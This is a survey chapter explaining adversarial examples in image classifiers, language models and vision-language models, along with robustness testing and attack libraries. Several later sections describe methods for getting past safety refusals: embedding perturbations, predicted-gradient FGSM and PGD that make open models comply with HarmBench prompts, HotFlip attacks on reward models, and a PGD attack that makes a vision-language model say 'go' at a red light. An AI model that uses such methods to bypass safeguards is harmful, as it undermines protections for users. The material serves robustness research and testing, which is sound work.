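### Useful patterns that people can't see

The theories described so far treat adversarial examples as mistakes that a better-trained network would not make. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are often responding to real patterns in the data that help them classify new images but that people cannot see.

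They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if this remains true under attack:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) within the budget > 0

For example, if the shape of an animal's ears gives an average of 0.4 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, the feature is robust. A fine texture that gives an average of 0.5, which the attacker can lower by 0.8, is useful on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

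To test whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as dog.
2. Use a small targeted perturbation to make an ordinary network label the image "dog".
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a cat, with the label "dog".
4. Train a new network only on images made this way.
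5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random for each image, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as assigning every cat image to the dog class. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
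|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every real cat a dog and get almost everything wrong. A network can score 43.7% only if the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

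Ilyas and colleagues also removed fragile features from a training set. For each training image, they took a random image and adjusted it until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images became fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network had almost no robustness. This suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data.

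The tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described also depend on directions in which images hardly vary, but these directions needn't help with classification, as they do in Ilyas and colleagues' account. Suppose two classes have centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and about 0.03 in the second. Using the first direction alone gives an accuracy of 84%. Using both gives more than 99.9%, because the centres are more standard deviations apart in the second direction. But the best classifier gives the second direction 100 times as much weight, so an attacker can cross the boundary from a class centre with a move of 0.11, compared with 1 if the classifier used only the first direction.

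Other researchers have disputed how much the relabelled training set proves. Gabriel Goh found that small traces of robust features leak into the version with random labels and account for some of its accuracy. This leakage can't explain the result for the version labelled by a fixed rule, because the robust features there point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without useful features, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training, and concludes that fragile features fail this test. Even if they do, ordinary training can still make a classifier depend on them.

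### Why adversarial examples transfer

If two networks learn the same fragile features, a perturbation that changes those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples, from which networks learned nothing useful, did not transfer to other networks. The comparison of designs is weaker evidence because there were only five, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might learn well from its images and share its errors for other reasons.

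Limited data can also produce transfer. In Schmidt and colleagues' first model, one perturbation per class makes every classifier trained on the same small set of examples fail about half the time. This would make transfer stronger between networks that share training images, and Szegedy and colleagues found that pattern when they trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. But their enlarged perturbations also fooled a network trained on the other half far more often than random noise did. Shared training images can't explain that result, which supports the idea that networks learn the same patterns from different samples.

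Targeted attacks seem to contradict the feature theory. The relabelled images show that a perturbation aimed at "dog" contains real dog features, but Liu and colleagues' targeted examples rarely produced the chosen label on another ImageNet network. This is probably because each perturbation contains only a weak trace of the features other networks use. That may not be enough to change an existing network's prediction for a single image, but a new network can learn the features by training on 50,000 perturbed images.

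### Does robustness reduce accuracy?

If fragile features are useful, a network that ignores them should be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial problem. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each averaging slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

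Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean also averages ±0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. So small a change can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

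In this setting, no classifier can be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of them, and there the classifier must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time, or its total error would exceed 1%. The attacker can imitate these cases by taking an input whose strong feature is right and making the weak features look like the other class. The altered inputs are indistinguishable from the natural cases, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. More training data doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier learned.

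The trade-off exists only because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that real images are closer to this case. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255. If images of different classes are always more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is right on every image, even after any permitted perturbation. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data.

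Their measurement covers only the images in the collection. Two images are at least 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if a single colour value differs by that much, and a few thousand photographs of each class leave large gaps between them. The classifier in the proof also requires knowledge of every possible image of each class. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some permitted changes made CIFAR-10 images unclear even to people, so the true classes may be closer together than the collected photographs are.

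Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier instead, while adversarial training finds the robust one.

### Features that share the same space

The feature theory explains what a network learns from its data but not how the network stores it. A layer with 512 units can hold 512 features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this kind of storage in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and suggested that it makes networks vulnerable.

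When feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), over all other features i

Suppose feature j overlaps with a hundred others by 0.1 each, and a normal image contains three of these at strength 1. They add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the network's reading of feature j. This is called interference, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker can instead add all hundred features at a strength of only 0.05. The interference is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network detects feature j even though it isn't there. The perturbation would look like noise, because the hundred features have nothing in common except their overlap with feature j.

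*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether networks are easier to attack when they use superposition, which means storing more features than they have units. The test used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled how much the features overlapped by changing how often each one appeared in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip when they stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition, and average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

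They could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the image classifier ResNet18. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the last group of layers of a ResNet18, unaltered images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by PGD activated 351.

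The evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, so robust networks may be easier to reconstruct because they represent less information. FGSM images activated only 128 features in the last layers, almost the same number as unaltered images. The many extra features that PGD images activate there may therefore result from PGD's repeated steps and not be necessary for every attack.

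Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. To make class k overtake class j under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker should choose

δ proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W converts the input into the hidden layer and w_k and w_j are the directions that the network reads as evidence for the two classes. If the features were at right angles, only inputs connected with those two classes would need to change. With overlap, inputs for unrelated classes change too. PGD's perturbations matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference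 between the two scores, which PGD is designed to follow.

Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in those networks became more similar. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar weaknesses. They also report that attacks on image classifiers have the structure they predicted, mainly in networks to which they had added a narrow layer before the output.

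Adversarial examples can occur without superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Szegedy and colleagues' linear MNIST classifiers calculated ten scores directly from 784 pixels, with no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, yet small perturbations caused them to misclassify digits.

### Can small perturbations influence people?

If invisible patterns carry information about an image's class, people might respond to them slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to several networks to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision, then made perturbations that fooled these networks at once. They showed people each image for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

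The perturbations made people choose wrong answers more often. Turning the same perturbation upside down before adding it had less effect, so the errors did not come only from poorer image quality. In another test, the image belonged to neither class, and people chose the class the attacker wanted more often than chance. But the budget was 32 brightness levels, four times the usual 8, and people could often see the change.

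Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People reliably chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels, but the rate was much closer to 50% than to 100%.

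The bias measured in the two experiments is much weaker than the effect on a network. Someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than another still sees a vase in both, while an ordinary network may label the vase a cat with high confidence. The results suggest that people share some of networks' sensitivity to these patterns but give them very little weight.

Theories that apply to every possible classifier can't explain why the same small perturbation fools a network but hardly affects a person. Schmidt and colleagues raised this objection to a 2018 proof by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, which sets limits on robustness that also apply to human vision.

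### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these explanations are compatible. Too little data makes it hard for a network to separate robust patterns from accidental ones, and ordinary training doesn't discourage it from using fragile patterns that improve its accuracy. The network could store both robust and fragile patterns in superposition. Bubeck and Sellke's law relies on the same geometry as the spheres, and under this law, whether a large network becomes smooth can still depend on its data and training.

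A classifier on the spheres becomes more robust only by making fewer errors, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, removing the last few errors makes a classifier fragile. Early adversarial training suggested a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because it made Mądry and colleagues' networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The best networks of 2023 were both more robust and more accurate than those networks, so extra data and better training removed much of the loss in accuracy. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory, and Yang and colleagues' view that training causes the trade-off, better than it fits a fixed limit in the data.

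The feature theory contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are meaningless pockets of error, because networks could not learn to recognise real images by training on meaningless perturbations. Nakkiran's counterexamples show that some perturbations are meaningless in this sense, so meaningful and meaningless perturbations both exist. Nobody has measured how common each kind is among the examples that standard attacks find.

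If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, a network with enough room to store every feature separately should be robust even after ordinary training. Under the feature theory, such a network would still rely on fragile patterns because they are useful. The linear MNIST classifiers are evidence for the feature theory, but they are far simpler than modern networks. A better test would be to remove superposition from a large image classifier without changing its training data, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this.

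## 2018–2026: Language and vision-language models

An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by any small amount, but can change text only by inserting, deleting or replacing whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No norm measures how much these edits alter the meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review replaces only one token, the smallest possible ℓ0 perturbation, but it reverses the opinion, so a sentiment classifier should change its answer. A paraphrase can replace nearly every token without changing the opinion.

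### Ranking word swaps with a gradient

The first thing a language model does with a token is look up its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Everything after that is continuous, so a backward pass can reach the embeddings. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this to rank every possible swap at once. If E_a is the embedding of the current token, E_b the embedding of a replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then

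change in loss ≈ (E_b − E_a) · g

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly gives a negative label to a review that calls a film "pleasing" in places but mostly routine. Each embedding has two numbers, and the gradient at "pleasing" is (0.5, −1).

| Replacement | Change in embedding | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfying | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| amusing | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
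| tiring | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The gradient ranks "satisfying" first, but "amusing" increases the loss more. Swapping in another token changes the embedding too much for the gradient to be reliable. The attacker therefore uses the ranking to make a shortlist and runs a forward pass on each candidate to find its actual loss. With 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 single swaps. Trying them all would take one forward pass each, while ranking them and checking the best hundred takes 101 forward passes and one backward pass.

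To make several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search. It keeps the few most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and adds another swap. Their version sums the gradient estimates for each swap, while some later versions score every shortlisted text with the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters. By changing at most 10% of an article's characters, they made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. People's median accuracy was 85.7% on the altered articles and 87.5% on the originals. Against a sentiment classifier that reads whole words, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. To preserve the meaning, they required each replacement word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as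 the original, and they did not replace common function words. These strict rules partly explain the low rate, so it isn't evidence that the classifier was robust.

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) attributes part of the weakness to large vocabularies and too little data. If 10,000 rare but neutral words each appear in three training reviews, about 2,500 will by chance appear only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. A classifier may learn these chance associations, and an attacker can then replace a word with a synonym that the classifier associates with the opposite label.

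### Perturbations that nobody can type

An attacker who can set the embeddings directly can shift each one slightly with FGSM or PGD, as if it were part of an image, instead of swapping tokens. But only the embeddings in the model's table correspond to tokens, so a shifted embedding almost never corresponds to any text. The perturbations in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) substantially changed the model's internal representations, but replacing each perturbed embedding with the nearest token recovered the original text, so a user could not reproduce the perturbations by typing the result.

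The success of attacks on embeddings overstates the risk from attackers who can only enter text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that an optimised embedding usually loses its effect when real tokens replace it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that embedding perturbations don't transfer directly between models, because each model has its own embedding space. People who run a downloaded model themselves can use these attacks, but they can also change the model's weights.

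A model that resists small embedding changes may still fail when someone changes the text, because replacing a token can move its embedding much further than the limit set on those changes. This matters for adversarial training, where developers use embedding perturbations to save computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) argues that searching over real tokens takes too long to repeat throughout training. Adding ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, for example, allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ combinations.

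Training on perturbed embeddings saves computation but protects less against HotFlip than training on real text changes. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, it lowered HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 87%, while training on real character changes lowered it to 69%. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a similar gap in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. HotFlip succeeded 95.3% of the time against the reward model without adversarial training, 92.7% after one-step embedding training, and 68.3% after training on HotFlip's own swaps.

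### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

FGSM's backward pass takes a lot of time on a large language model. In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replaced that pass with a guess based on the hidden state, h, the list of numbers that a layer inside the model computes for each token:

predicted gradient = A · h + b

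The matrix A and the list b come from a linear regression fitted to hidden states and true gradient directions, which were recorded during ordinary forward and backward passes on sample prompts. For a new prompt, the attack runs the forward pass only as far as the chosen layer, multiplies the hidden state by A, adds b, and takes an FGSM step with the predicted gradient.

Suppose the hidden state h is a single number, and the sample prompts have h = 1, 2 and 3 with gradients of −1, 1 and 3. The regression then predicts a gradient of 2h − 3, which is 2 for a new prompt with h = 2.5. If the true gradient is 0.4, the prediction is five times the true value, but FGSM still takes the correct step because it uses only the sign.

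Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using prompts that each model normally refuses. They counted an attack as successful if the perturbed embeddings made the model comply. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with about 4 billion weights.

| Attack | Gradient | Success rate | Perturbations per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Exact | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
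| FGSM | Predicted | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| PGD, 2 steps | Exact | 16.5% | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 2 steps | Predicted | 6.5% | 30.8 | 2.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Exact | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Predicted | 3.9% | 6.3 | 0.25 |

For FGSM, using the predicted gradient produces perturbations about twelve times as fast, though they succeed about half as often, so successes per second rise by 532%. The uncertainty is considerable, but the rate still roughly triples at the unfavourable ends of both 95% intervals.

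Successes per second is a useful measure when many adversarial examples are needed and any prompts will do, as in adversarial training, but it is a poor measure for testing a fixed set of prompts. On 1,000 prompts, these rates would give about 68 successes with predicted FGSM, 126 with exact FGSM and 356 with exact ten-step PGD. Repeating the fast attack wouldn't add successes, since FGSM makes the same perturbation every time.

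The timings also cover only computing the perturbation, not generating the model's reply, judging that reply, or fitting A and b. In a separate test of a one-step ℓ2 attack on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts, whereas the main benchmark, HarmBench, has 320 test prompts.

Extra steps don't help because the predictions are rough. In the same test on Qwen2.5-3B, a predictor fitted and tested on HarmBench got 61% of the gradient's signs right, compared with 50% for guessing. If all the slopes were equally steep, a step with 61% of its signs right would have 22% of the exact step's effect, because the 39% that are wrong cancel most of the gain. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors compound over multiple steps. On a second benchmark, every attack on Qwen3-4B with predicted gradients failed on all 50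 prompts, while ten-step PGD with exact gradients succeeded on 30%.

Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients to shortlist token swaps, then chose among them by computing the true loss with forward passes, which makes prediction errors matter less. Success rates stayed close to those of attacks using exact gradients, and where the attacks worked at all, successes per second roughly doubled.

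### Why a straight line might work

The theoretical argument for a linear prediction concerns infinitely wide networks. If one trains many such networks from different random weights, the hidden state H and the gradient G at a given input jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. The best guess of G from H is then exactly linear:

E[G | H] = μ_G + Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ (H − μ_H)

Here μ_G and μ_H are the averages of the gradient and the hidden state, Σ_GH measures how the two vary together, and Σ_HH measures how the hidden state varies. The matrix A is Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹. In the example with three prompts, the covariance is 4/3 and the variance is 2/3, so the slope is 2.

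This formula could still differ from prompt to prompt. The same A and b work for every prompt only if the averages and covariances are the same everywhere. Ciosek and colleagues derive this from stationarity, the assumption that the relation between two inputs depends only on the difference between them. They prove stationarity for an artificial embedding made of sines and cosines, and don't claim that real language models have it. The theory also averages over many random networks, whereas an attacker has a single trained network and many prompts. In that case, they prove only that the regression gives the best linear predictor, which may still predict poorly.

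The predictor is specific to the model, the layer, the attack's objective and the kind of prompt, so a tester has to refit it whenever one of these changes. Predicting the gradient more accurately also doesn't reliably make the attack more successful. On HarmBench prompts, a predictor fitted to a different benchmark got slightly fewer of the gradient's signs right than one fitted to HarmBench, but its attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 12.6%.

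### Pixels again

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which the language model processes together with the text embeddings. Anyone who supplies the image can change its pixels by small amounts, so the image attacks and their norm budgets apply again.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model, using a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. The attacker had full access to the model and used PGD to alter the photograph, raising the logit for "go" relative to "stop". After 4 steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher by 1.3. The logit for "go" was higher by 4.2 after 8 steps and by 8.1 after 20, which made "go" about 3,400 times as probable as "stop".

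This attack can target any token in the model's vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier can only return a label from a fixed list. NVIDIA also made the model answer "eject", which a programmer expecting one of two words might not have handled. A version confined to a patch worked only when the patch was placed exactly. To work in other positions, it would need the averaging over views that Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle.

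Running PGD on a whole vision-language model requires a backward pass through both the language model and the image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) saves computation by attacking the encoder alone. If the encoder has 0.4 billion weights and the language model has 7 billion, a pass through the encoder takes roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of a pass through both. The paper leaves open whether the resulting images transfer to models with other designs.

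Some newer models convert pictures into discrete tokens, but they lack the protection that text has because an attacker can still alter the continuous pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes an attack that moves the picture's embedding as far as possible from its original position just before the conversion to tokens. The attack therefore doesn't need a gradient for the conversion, which has none. A hundred steps of the attack were enough to fool classifiers built on these tokens.

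Testers now commonly use settings from image classification. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 steps of Auto-PGD with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 on captioning and question answering. At 8/255, according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the open model LLaVA fails almost completely with its original encoder, while adversarially trained encoders preserve part of its performance. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports a smaller decline of 36 points in the accuracy of one version of LLaVA at a budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attacker replace the whole image, so any remaining correct answers come either from questions that can be answered without the image or from a weak attack.

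Adversarial training can considerably raise a model's scores under attack. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a defended LLaVA on 300 photographs, using an existing 300-step attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the share of captions that still named the right object from 38.7% to 85.3%, and question-answering accuracy from 36.3% to 79.4%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than 2 points. The largest gain came when the training budget matched the attack's. The defence may still fail against an attack designed for it, as many image defences did after resisting existing attacks.

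### When is an answer wrong?

Most of those tests have a correct answer to compare with, but open-ended text often doesn't. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An image attack has to stay close to the original image because the correct label depends on it. When a developer wants a model never to produce certain content, the requirement applies to every possible input, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural limit on what the attacker can submit. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is also a matter of judgement. Under a careless definition, an attack counts as successful even if the model only repeats harmful text that was already in the prompt.

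Searching for adversarial examples is also harder, because gradients give only rough guidance about which tokens to change. Rando and colleagues point out that people still find worse failures by hand than automated attacks do. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image classifier. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both models miss the same harmful answers and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

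Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that researchers have merely moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but reply that most still fail under the worst ones. The claim in the paper's full title, that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", is stronger than its argument supports, because poor measurements make progress hard to see but don't show that there is none. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, like those that norm budgets once provided for images.

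Tamber and colleagues study one such problem. A search engine's retriever finds passages that may answer a query, and a reranker puts them in order. An attack on either succeeds if an irrelevant passage comes first. An attack on a reward model succeeds if a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Neither test requires a judge to decide what is harmful, but the first assumes that the edits haven't made the passage relevant. The table shows HotFlip's success rate with up to 512 edits and its average number of edits, counting each failure as 512. The combined training used several kinds of attack.

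| Model | Before adversarial training | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100%, 16 edits | 100%, 24 edits |
| Reranker | 97.9%, 62 edits | 94.5%, 151 edits |
| Reward model | 95.3%, 94 edits | 64.7%, 272 edits |

After training, the attack needed 50% more edits to fool the retriever, an improvement that the success rate alone doesn't show. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller limit on edits would make all these models look more robust than they are. HotFlip wasn't always the best attack. Swaps suggested by a separate language model, which need no access to the target's gradients, fooled the untrained reward model 99.3% of the time with an average of 49 edits. Robustness to swaps also didn't reliably protect against the insertion of an irrelevant sentence.

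### Do larger models resist better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked text classifiers built on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. The main attack added a few tokens to the end of each text, using gradients to propose candidates and forward passes to choose among them. On film reviews, it fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. But size alone didn't reliably help, since on spam the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

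Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also harder to attack with tokens added slightly before the end of the text, though no model was reliably robust to tokens added at the beginning.

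Howe and colleagues then found that, at every model size they tested, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation needed for an attack, but less than doubled it. Larger models started from a better position, however, and they suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) also attributes the partial robustness of a reward model with 7 billion weights to its size, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of training. Howe and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest is small by current standards, so their trend would favour the defenders of today's largest models only if it held far outside the range they measured.

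## 2018–2026: Testing a model before release

In most of computer security, people still find the best attacks, but image classifiers are an exception. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD broke defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could. A developer can therefore do much of a robustness test with published software, although someone still has to choose the attacks and check whether they are working.

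### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to release a classifier for small colour photographs and has 10,000 labelled test images (all image counts in this example are hypothetical). It first writes down a threat model, in which the attacker knows the weights and every step of the defence, can change each colour value by up to 8 levels on a 256-level scale, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. The company sets this limit on changes before running the first attack so that nobody can choose one later to suit the results.

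The first version of the classifier rounds every colour value to one of a few levels to try to erase small perturbations. It classifies 9,300 unaltered images correctly. FGSM fools it on none of them and twenty-step PGD on 100, so a developer who stopped here would report a robust accuracy of 92%. AutoAttack then leaves 1,100 images correct, and nearly all of its successes come from Square Attack. When a black-box attack succeeds more often than the gradient attacks, it suggests gradient masking, and the tester finds that the rounding makes the gradients zero. An adaptive attack that skips the rounding in the backward pass fools the classifier on every image.

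The developer removes the rounding, retrains the network on PGD examples and restarts the test. The table counts each forward or backward pass as one and excludes passes that only check a final label.

| Stage | Images attacked | Passes per image | Total passes | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| FGSM | 8,500 | 2 | 17,000 | 6,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 6,000 | 40 | 240,000 | 5,000 |
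| AutoAttack | 5,000 | 8,800 | 44,000,000 | 4,700 |
| Adaptive attack | 4,700 | 4,000 | 18,800,000 | 4,650 |

The AutoAttack row uses the earlier estimate of 8,800 passes for a surviving image. It also counts all 8,800 passes for each of the 300 images on which AutoAttack succeeds before finishing, so the true total would be a little lower. The adaptive attack is assumed to make ten runs of 200 gradient steps, with a loss chosen for this network.

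The whole test takes about 63.1 million passes. Running every attack on all 10,000 images would take 128.4 million, so running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones saves 65.4 million passes, or 51%, without changing the final score.

FGSM and PGD contribute very little to this saving. AutoAttack also drops each image once one of its attacks succeeds, so without the two early stages it would have started with 3,500 more images. If its first Auto-PGD run fooled the network on all of them, the extra work would be 700,000 passes, compared with 257,000 for FGSM and PGD. The early stages therefore save less than 1% of the total. They are more useful during development, when a quick attack after each change can expose a weak model long before the full test.

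Running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to fool can also hide a warning sign of masked gradients. The table can't show whether FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, because PGD isn't run on the images that FGSM fooled. The tester should also run FGSM, PGD and Square Attack separately on the same 500 random images, which takes about 2.5 million extra passes, or 4% of the number in the main test. On the same images, the tester can raise the perturbation budget until every pixel may take any value, and check that accuracy falls to zero.

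Every fix that changes the weights requires a new test. Adversarial examples saved from the previous version provide a quick first check, since each takes only one forward pass, but a real attacker would make new ones for the new model. After many rounds of fixing and retesting, the model may become fitted to the test images. Keeping a separate set of images for the final test avoids this.

The company could report that the classifier labels 85.0% of unaltered images correctly, and at most 46.5% when an attacker with full knowledge of the model can change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The report should also give the exact model version and list the attacks, their settings and the software used.

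### Attack libraries

Testers can take the standard attacks from free software libraries. CleverHans, one of the earliest, came from researchers at Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and many other institutions. Version 2.1.0, from 2018, contained eleven attacks, including L-BFGS, FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and code for adversarial training. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* explains that shared code is useful because, without it, a high score may mean that a model is robust or only that someone programmed the attack badly.

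The report asks testers to state the library's version, the attacks and every setting. If the developers fix an error that changes benchmark results, they increase the first number in the version, and scores from before and after the fix are not comparable. The report's sample sentence for reporting results gives accuracy under FGSM alone, which is no longer acceptable as a robustness test.

In 2017, Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen released Foolbox, which emphasizes finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), released in 2018, also covers attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or reveal private records, and it works with decision trees as well as neural networks. Microsoft's Counterfit (2021) is a command-line tool that runs attacks from other libraries, including ART. Microsoft's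 red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find faults, released PyRIT in 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists PyRIT as a tool for automating attacks on language models over several turns of conversation.

New versions of the ART and Foolbox libraries were still coming out in 2024, but the last major version of CleverHans dates from 2021. Old research code often stops working. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the published code for 211 papers on defences and succeeded with only 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. Before choosing a library, a tester should check the date of its latest release and whether it supports the software that runs the model.

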